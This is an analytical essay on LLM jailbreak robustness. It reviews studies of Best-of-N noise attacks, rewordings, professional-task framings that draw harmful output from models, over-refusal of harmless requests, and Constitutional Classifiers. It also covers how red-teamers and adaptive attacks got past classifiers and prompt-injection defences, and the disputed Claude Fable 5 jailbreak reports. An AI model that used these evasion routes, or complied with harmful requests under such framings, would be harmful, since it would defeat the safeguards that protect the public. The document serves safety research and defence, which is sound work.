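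Models are also less likely to refuse when most of a document is harmless. In documents of about 1,000 tokens, reducing the hateful share from 100% to 10% raised the harmful-reply rate by 29 to 49 percentage points in four of the six models. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a news report may quote a hateful passage. Separate safety classifiers can also miss hateful text when harmless text surrounds it. When Llama Guard 2 checked GPT-5.2's inputs, no harmful translations got through if the hateful texts were submitted alone, but 95.7% did if news articles surrounded them. Checking the input in pieces of at most 300 words reduced this to 17.0%. OpenAI's Moderation API let 5.3% through when it checked the whole input and 1.1% when it checked pieces.

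### Training a model to refuse harmful documents

If the gap comes from missing training examples, adding them should help. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with between 10 and 2,000 harmful documents, each paired with a refusal. In each run, they used refusals from a single task, such as summarising, then tested the model on four other tasks.

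After training on only ten refusals, the models still processed more than 90% of the harmful documents. After training on 500 refusals to summarise, Llama 2 processed 38.0% of the harmful documents on the other four tasks. When the 500 refusals came from one of the other tasks, the figure was between 54% and 62%. Fu and colleagues conclude that training works best on the task with the weakest safeguards, which they take to be summarising.

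For Llama 2, summarising gave the best result at every training size from 100 examples up. For Llama 1, it was best only with 2,000 examples, when the rate on the other tasks fell to 22.0%, and with 500 it was the worst of the five. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the Llama 2 results.

The training also made Llama 1 much less useful, but had little effect on Llama 2's usefulness. Fu and colleagues report that after training on 500 examples, Llama 1 rejected about 30% of harmless documents from BeaverTails and about 80% of news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection SummAttacker's designers also used. Its defence was best after training on 2,000 refusals to summarise, but it then summarised only 28% of the news articles. Llama 2 still summarised 98% of them after the same training. Its smaller improvement is therefore more impressive, since a model that refuses nearly everything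 will also refuse harmful documents.

Spreading the refusal examples across all five tasks helped with correcting capitals, the hardest task. After training with 500 examples, Llama 2 corrected the capitals in 30% of harmful documents, down from 75% when all the examples came from that task. It still summarised 96% of the news articles, but Llama 1's rate fell to 29%.

These experiments show that refusal learned for one task extends to others. This is a limited kind of carry-over, because the behavior is refusal in both cases. Fu and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the summaries or edit the harmless articles.

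### Whether processing supplied text is a failure

All these studies count translating or summarizing a harmful document as a failure, but there are good reasons not to. A moderator may need a summary of an extremist pamphlet, and a lawyer may need to translate a threat sent to a client. The user already has the document, so a faithful summary adds little to their ability to do harm. Refusing may only hinder people who have to deal with such material.

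OpenAI's published policy has partly taken this side. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Mowshowitz summarised the rules for supplied text in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version. Models may transform "restricted" content, such as hazardous information or sensitive personal data, when the user provides it, but not sexual content involving minors.

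The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice, although it classifies risks differently. The permission to transform supplied content has therefore probably survived, but its limits may have changed. OpenAI may want its models to give some of the replies that researchers count as failures.

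Chu and colleagues take the opposite view and compare the model to a professional. They cite a translators' association whose code of ethics requires members to refuse material that could harm the public. They also mention a man convicted in a US court of supporting Al Qaeda, whose case included translating its books and videos into English. Translation can do harm by giving a dangerous text new readers, even if the person who asks for the translation learns nothing from it.

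The disagreement is largely about how much harm the model's work adds. A summary usually removes detail, a translation lets more people read the text, and an explanation or extension can add knowledge the user didn't have. On this view, the high rates for translation and summarising are easier to defend than the 35% for explaining a harmful text and the 27% for extending it. It also matters who is asking and why, which a model often can't know from a document and a one-line instruction. We can't tell from a refusal rate which replies were mistakes without also measuring the added harm.

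### Harmful content inside work tasks

The defence that the user already has the harmful text doesn't apply when the model writes it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models*, studied professional tasks that seem to need such content. For example, someone building a system to detect abusive messages needs examples of abuse to test it on. The team collected 53 tasks from eight fields, including computational biology. For each task, at least one leading model produced material it would normally withhold, and no model refused any task outright.

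For three of the tasks, Wu and colleagues measured failures on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The worst-case failure rate averaged 95.3% across GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. This average uses the worst result over the tasks and three ways of running them, so it overstates how often a model fails on a typical attempt. Even averaged over all three tasks, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 91.7% when it worked as an agent, carrying out the steps by itself. The same model had almost completely resisted a different kind of jailbreak, which planted the opening of its reply.

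Newer models failed more consistently than older ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to capability, since a model must understand a complex task to work out that harmful content would complete it. They also found that the failure rate was 97% with authentic tasks and 43% with invented ones, which suggests that a plausible excuse alone is less effective than a task the model recognises as real.

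They argue that competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can't explain these failures because both assume an attacker, and here there is none. That seems too strong, because a conflict between finishing a job and withholding harmful content can arise whatever the user intends. In the benchmark test, the researchers also chose the harmful requests and built them into the tasks, much as an attacker would.

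If models refused all such work, they would reject reasonable requests, such as one for a few abusive sentences to test a filter. But working instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if a legitimate program needs them as input. The model has to assess what harm the content could do outside the task, and the instruction to complete the task contains little information about that.

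## Experiments on whether robustness carries over to refusal

No published study appears to test the same models on both perturbed summarisation and jailbreaks and report how closely the results agree. The nearest comparison uses short classification tasks instead of summarisation.

### Ordinary tasks and jailbreaks in the same models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests, then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on each safety benchmark and their capability rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed rankings. For jailbreaks, a higher score means more attacks failed.

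| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE, sentences with typos, swapped words or paraphrases | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++, sentences with stronger word changes | 0.458 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 |
| TAP | −0.428 |
| GCG suffixes | −0.284 |

More capable models did better on altered text but, if anything, slightly worse against jailbreaks. With only 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 or -0.39 to be clearly different from zero. Of the three negative correlations, only the one for TAP is that strong.

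*Safetywashing* compares each benchmark with capability and not with the other benchmarks, but its figures limit what the missing correlations could be. If two tests have correlations a and b with capability, their correlation with each other must lie between:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For AdvGLUE and TAP, a is 0.655 and b is −0.428, so their correlation must lie between −0.96 and 0.40. The upper limit is 0.51 when TAP is replaced by human-written jailbreaks and 0.54 when it is replaced by GCG. These models therefore could not have shown a strong positive correlation between robustness to altered text and resistance to jailbreaks, but a moderate one was possible.

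This is the best available evidence against carry-over, but AdvGLUE scores mostly measure how well a model does the task at all. They are accuracies on altered text, not drops in accuracy relative to the unaltered text, and the unaltered version of the benchmark had almost the same correlation with capability (0.617).

The other weakness is that the kind of attack may matter as much as the behaviour. Ren and colleagues also tested image classifiers, and found that ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on naturally confusing photographs but −0.418 with accuracy under a gradient attack. Both tests measure object recognition, so a split like the one in the table need not come from a difference between an ordinary task and refusal.

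*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* comes closer to testing summarisation. It covers both jailbreaks and everyday noise, such as spelling mistakes, emojis and off-topic sentences, and its noise test includes articles from CNN/DailyMail. However, it combines the articles with other open-ended tasks in a single score, so readers can't use it to rank the models on summarisation alone.

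Robustness may not be a general trait even across ordinary tasks. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that differed in wording, formatting, examples or randomness. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

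Some of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right will usually give the same answer to different versions of a question. But if a model is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 24 versions right for only about 38% of questions. On film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. A model that does a task well therefore seems to handle variations of it too.

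If the same holds for refusal, how consistently a model refuses would depend on how well it has learned to refuse, not on how well it summarises. This is an extrapolation, since Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested neither refusal nor strong attacks. They also found exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was consistent on 78% of one set of reading questions and GPT-OSS-20B on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only one point. Some models may therefore be more consistent than others for reasons unrelated to the task.

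### Random noise, tried many times

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested refusal with much the same noise that other researchers use on summarisers. They randomly changed the capitalisation, scrambled letters and altered characters in 159 harmful requests, then sent up to 10,000 noisy versions of each to leading models of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help with 0.6% of the requests when asked once, without noise. At least one noisy version succeeded for 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and for 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o gave harmful help with 89% of the requests within 10,000 attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%. People checked every reply the automatic judge flagged, but they counted incomplete help as a success.

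Repetition explains only part of the attack's success. Chatbots choose words partly at random, so sending an unchanged request 500 times also produces some successes. In three leading models, 500 noisy versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unchanged copies did. The attack also kept working when Hughes and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from the models' replies, though its final success rates were 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower.

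However, when the researchers sent the successful prompts again, they worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern explaining which changes had worked. Best-of-N keeps sampling until an unlikely reply turns up, whereas GCG searches for an input that makes compliance likely.

A low failure rate per attempt becomes a high one over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

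1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. After 500 attempts, that chance is over 99%.

The same sensitivity would look harmless in most summarisation studies, because they report average scores. If one typo in 100 ruined a summary, the average ROUGE score would hardly change, and a researcher would call the model robust. Tests of refusal report the best of many attempts, since an attacker who wants forbidden help needs only one failure. A researcher could therefore call a summariser robust and a refusing model fragile when both are equally sensitive to noise, purely because the tests are scored differently.

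In practice, an attempt is more likely to succeed on some requests than on others. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but only 43% of the requests will succeed within 100 attempts each, and more attempts can never raise that figure above 50%.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models this variation. Each request has its own average success rate, p, and −log p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. For one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the curve has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A request at the mean succeeds on 1.2% of attempts and has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A request one standard deviation harder succeeds on 0.2% of attempts and has a 19% chance. As attempts continue, the requests that have not yet succeeded are increasingly the hard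 ones, so each further success takes longer.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, −log(success rate) = a × N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts, to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli argues that no fixed exponent fits the whole range, because the exponent drifts as N grows. Extrapolating a fixed curve far beyond the data could therefore mislead developers.

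Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the embeddings rather than the text, in models with at most nine billion parameters. The noise level differed between models, so the success rates do not show which model is safest.

### A handful of rewordings

Ordinary rewordings can change a refusal within a few attempts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

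No rewording was reliably more dangerous than the original. Of 20 comparisons of a reworded version with the original, six showed a clear difference, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. But the requests that got harmful help varied with the wording. Between 5% and 13% of requests that a model handled safely in the original wording got harmful help in at least one other version. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help for 14.9% of requests in the original wording, but 27.8% of requests got harmful help in at least one of the five versions.

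Zhou and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain this. They kept randomness to a minimum and sent each request in its original wording five times to two of the models. The text of the replies often changed, but none of the 370 requests went from getting a safe reply to getting an unsafe one. The rewording therefore caused the unsafe replies, at least in those two models.

Small changes to a prompt can stop a model from refusing a request, just as they can make a summary worse. They can also make a model refuse a request it had wrongly answered, but an average over all the requests would hide this.

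*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) examines where refusals fail. The study began with 65 requests that GPT-4o refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 refused, and reworded each 25 times, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. Heverin calls these attempts prompt injection, although the user is simply asking for forbidden material.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
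| Rewordings that got at least partial help | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Requests with at least one success in 25, if attempts were independent | 67% | 74% |
| Requests with at least one success in 25, as observed | 28% | 32% |

The gap between the last two rows shows that failures cluster strongly by what the user asked for, which mattered much more than how they phrased it. Requests for the text of ransom notes got through 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never did.

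Some of the rewordings asked for a more general or limited answer, so a model that complied may have been responding to a milder request. This makes the success rates a little hard to interpret, but it does not explain why they differed between ransom notes and malware, since both kinds of request were reworded in the same ways.

The clustering suggests that refusal differs from summarisation. Tests on summarisers usually treat articles as interchangeable samples of one skill, but refusal looks more like a collection of separate habits, some firm and some weak, so an average over many harmful requests is a poor measure of any one habit.

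### Training against one kind of attack

Robustness gained through training might still carry over even if natural robustness does not. The first test is whether training against one jailbreak makes a model more robust to another.

HarmBench, the benchmark from which Hughes and colleagues took their requests, came with a model trained against GCG. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) kept a pool of suffixes, improved them throughout training, and taught the model to refuse requests that contained them. The model resisted GCG far better than other open models did, but attacks that use readable prompts, such as PAIR and TAP, still worked fairly often. DASum, the summariser trained on edited articles, was tested only on the attack that had produced those articles, and that test could easily have missed a similar weakness.

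Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this narrowness by altering the model's internal activations instead of using any particular text. The trainer changes the activations in whatever way makes a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. AdvSumm trains a summariser in nearly the same way, but the target is a correct summary instead of a refusal. In 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that latent adversarial training protected against jailbreaks better than HarmBench's training, with far less computation.

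Abbas and colleagues reported in 2025 that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal in fewer internal directions. The trained model withstood the removal of a refusal direction calculated from another model, but became more vulnerable to the removal of its own.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko instead tried to spread refusal more widely through the model. They identified the neurons most involved in refusing, switched them off gradually during fine-tuning, and trained the rest of the model to keep refusing without them. Attacks on the fine-tuned model had little success, even when they disabled three times as many neurons as had been enough to break the original.

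The training also made the models more resistant to a broad range of black-box jailbreaks, even though the training data included no examples of them. It cut the success rate of some attacks by up to about 90%, and the result held for four models from three companies. This is the clearest sign among these experiments that robust training can generalise, but it generalised from one way of breaking refusal to others, and the training rewarded refusal throughout.

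Other methods generalise less evenly. Circuit breaking trains a model so that producing a harmful reply disrupts its internal processing. The Best-of-N attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with this defence, compared with 94% for a similar model without it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that safety training by reinforcement learning improved robustness more for expert advice and disinformation than for other kinds of harm.

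Robust training of summarisers carries over to new documents about as well as robust training of refusal carries over to new attacks. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model to keep its summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles stable, its summaries of biomedical papers also became more stable. The same happened when they trained on XSum and tested on CNN/DailyMail. None of these experiments tested whether robust training on either summarising or refusal carries over to the other.

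### Harmless fine-tuning and refusal

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used sets of harmless instructions, after which both models complied with more harmful requests. In the later experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, training Llama 2 on SamSum's chat summaries had the same effect.

Training a chat model to summarise robustly would probably not strengthen refusal. A training set of news articles contains no harmful requests, so the model could lose its ability to refuse without any increase in the training loss. Every example also trains the model to start the task immediately. Safety training works largely through the first few tokens of a reply, and fine-tuning on SamSum weakened refusal much less when those tokens were protected, so this habit is a plausible cause of the weakened refusal.

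Robust training teaches a model to write the same summary despite small changes to the article. If this carried over to requests, the model might become less sensitive to the single word that turns a harmless request into a harmful one. *AdvSumm* does not show whether this happens, because Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues left chatbot-style models to future work.

Robust training could instead strengthen refusal, because a model that learns to understand text despite typos and odd synonyms might recognise a disguised request more easily. A researcher could separate these possibilities by fine-tuning two copies of a chat model on the same articles and summaries, one with perturbations and one without, and testing both on jailbreaks. The copy trained without perturbations would show how much fine-tuning alone weakens refusal, and the difference between the two copies would show the effect of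 the robust training.

### Scale and reasoning time

Summarisation results might still be a rough guide to refusal if larger models were better at both tasks. Some evidence supports this for plain requests. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small language models with more general knowledge were much better at refusing openly harmful requests.

The relationship between knowledge and refusal depended on the attack. SimpleAdaptive, a readable attack that disguises the user's intent, was more likely to succeed against models with more knowledge, and the paper suggests that their skill at following instructions made them more vulnerable. For Crescendo, which builds up over several turns, knowledge made no clear difference. A study that tested refusal only with plain requests could therefore find a strong correlation with summarisation that would shrink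 or reverse under real jailbreaks.

Newer models are not consistently safer either. Li, Zhen and colleagues compared 32 open models and found that Mistral's December 2025 model was much harder to attack than its 2023 predecessor. But three models released between July and September 2025 (openPangu-Embedded-7B, Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air) did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year old. Li, Zhen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to training data and methods, and to how much each developer invested in safety.

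Having models reason before they answer has worked better, though results are mixed. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that o1-preview and o1-mini generally became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer, with important exceptions. In the 32-model comparison, reasoning helped against attacks that planted the opening of the model's answer, but not against ordinary jailbreak prompts.

Longer reasoning may also improve refusal without making summaries more robust. It can help a model detect a harmful request hidden in a strange prompt, which requires a judgement about the request as a whole. A summariser has to get each name and number right, and typos made GPT-5.4 less accurate even when it reasoned at length.

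### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a gain in robustness means little without a test on harmless requests.

Safety training tends to make models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. If a model learns to refuse a request about stealing documents from an office, it may also learn to refuse one about retrieving them "legally and securely" from a filing cabinet. The models refused such requests less often as the researchers reworded them to be less similar to the harmful examples.

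*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each refusal in the training data into a stock phrase that declines and an explanation of why. The stock phrases were also a significant cause of needless refusals, apparently because they encourage a model to react to surface cues instead of meaning.

These needless refusals are also sensitive to small changes in wording. Zhou and colleagues ran the same rewordings on 250 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, and models newly refused between 6% and 18% of them in at least one version. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this effect was larger than the rise in harmful help. The two sets of requests differed in subject and difficulty, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but rewording led models both to refuse some harmless requests and to help with some harmful ones.

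*DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text, found that the models that refused most often tended to be the least stable. Minor changes to the input shifted the refusal rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini by more than 25 percentage points, but shifted those of the Gemini and GPT-5 families by less than five on average. Most of the changes made models refuse more often. A high refusal rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a model refuses for the right reasons.

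Training a model to refuse harmful documents can directly impair summarisation. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 1 this way, it also refused most ordinary news articles, though Llama 2 rarely did.

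## Red teams and deployed systems

A deployed chatbot usually has protections beyond its training to refuse harmful requests. Its developer may add safety classifiers, monitor accounts for misuse, and update both when someone reports an attack. The developer usually keeps the weights private, so an attacker can't compute gradients on the target. Companies also invite people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

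### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the best-documented example of such a defence in 2025. The defence's "constitution" lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For example, it allows explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turn the list of categories into training data. A model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. Software then varies them by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers fine-tune two language models as classifiers on these examples and a pool of harmless text. One checks the user's prompt and the other the reply.

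The output classifier has to judge unfinished replies, because users see the text as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the score at token t is:

(1 − w) × estimate at t + w × highest estimate so far

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The third score is 0.2 when w is 0 and 0.7 when w is 1. Setting w to 1 matches how the system works in use, since it can't take back a decision to stop. But training with w at 1 from the start can be unstable, because only the token with the highest estimate receives a correction.

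Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

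The main test with people used an earlier prototype rather than the low-overhead system. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

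In many of the best reports, participants also exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the defence. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected topics to score well.

A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline universal one.

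The most successful methods in the demonstration were ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and prompt injection. Participants in the earlier test reported similar methods, and some used other language models to help them. Neither list includes optimised suffixes. Sharma and colleagues say the output classifier stops many established universal attacks, including GCG.

They also replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the two-month test. These succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training, 14% on one with it, and 0.5% once both classifiers were added. The participants had written the prompts to get past classifiers, which probably makes refusal training look weaker than it is. Still, most of the protection in this test came from the classifiers, not the model. Even if robust summarising did predict reliable refusal, a company could learn little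 from it about how hard such a system is to misuse.

### The January 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or have the model reply in a code that made no sense without the prompt. Both attacks worked because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the reply.

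The new design uses a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. To save computation, a first stage screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, this first stage is a probe on the model's activations, similar in principle to Google's. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

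In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation, relative to the older design | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
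| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system before it, 198,000 attempts would still reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time.

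Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% when measured alongside the new versions, so the change of design accounts for little of that drop.

No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final version. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. US CAISI and UK AISI, the government bodies that test advanced models, had already broken earlier classifiers. They found a universal jailbreak serious enough to prompt a redesign, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated black-box method that also got past the classifiers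 on newer Claude models.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The fall from 86% to 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of prompts. The set included new kinds of attack and some designed to evade classifiers, but no prompt could be revised after it failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters by adapting an attack to each of 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

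The attacks used four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. In the automated attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results, and uses the best ones to propose more. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, but RPO and Circuit Breakers were meant to stop jailbreaks.

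| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful replies | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
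| PIGuard | Classifies inputs as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Against a standard fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held attack success rates to as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%. Such results show that a defence stops those particular attacks, but not that it will stop an attacker who keeps trying. Designers who used similar attacks during development may also have fitted their defence to them. In tests by Chu, Liu and colleagues, Prompt Guard had cut the success rate of one well-known template to zero.

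Nasr and colleagues gave their adapted attacks advantages that a real attacker might lack. They set no tight limit on computation, and for the classifiers they gave the search the confidence score after each attempt. A company can hide that score and block an account after hundreds of failed attempts. They also accept that classifiers are useful against less skilled attackers. Their results are a reason to distrust low success rates on fixed sets of attacks, but they didn't test Constitutional Classifiers, and the results don't show that every deployed system fails nine times in ten.

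Gradients contributed little to the main results, which give a gradient attack's success rate for only one defence, RPO. The rate there was 96%, slightly below that of reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching over text directly. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants' combined efforts succeeded every time. Because this compares one program with a crowd, it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. The agents in *Claudini* have since improved the gradient methods, but these methods still need a model with open weights.

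### Three reports about Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Within days, three separate reports of jailbreaks appeared, which news coverage sometimes conflated.

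The first came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots as proof of having "liberated" the model. Anthropic replied in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It also said that the separate classifiers keep working when someone persuades the model to continue after a refusal. Getting past a refusal is a jailbreak by the definition used here, but Anthropic was counting only jailbreaks that also defeat the classifiers and give real help with something dangerous.

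The second came from UK AISI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes its red-team lead, Xander Davies, as saying that the team had a jailbreak for single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of malicious action. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, so his account is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found one.

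The third report, by researchers at Amazon, led the US Commerce Department to order Anthropic on 12 June to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

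*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, says the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter cited laws on exporting civilian technology that foreign intelligence services could use, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit task could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

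Anthropic's explanation depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. An attacker can therefore get past a classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon technique fell within this margin, and argued that a general rule of recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases.

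Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and says she was not paid, agreed. In passages Willison quotes, she explains that Fable refused to review code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. She thinks the model behaved as it should, since removing this ability would make it worse at fixing bugs.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic, saying it had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. These accounts are hard to reconcile without the correspondence.

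The legal basis was also contested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. The law firm accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the government's concern some factual basis. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

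On 26 June, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, it withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. According to DW, Lutnick also wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

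By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If Moussouris is right about the technique, the new classifier made the product less useful without making it much safer.

### A scale for severity

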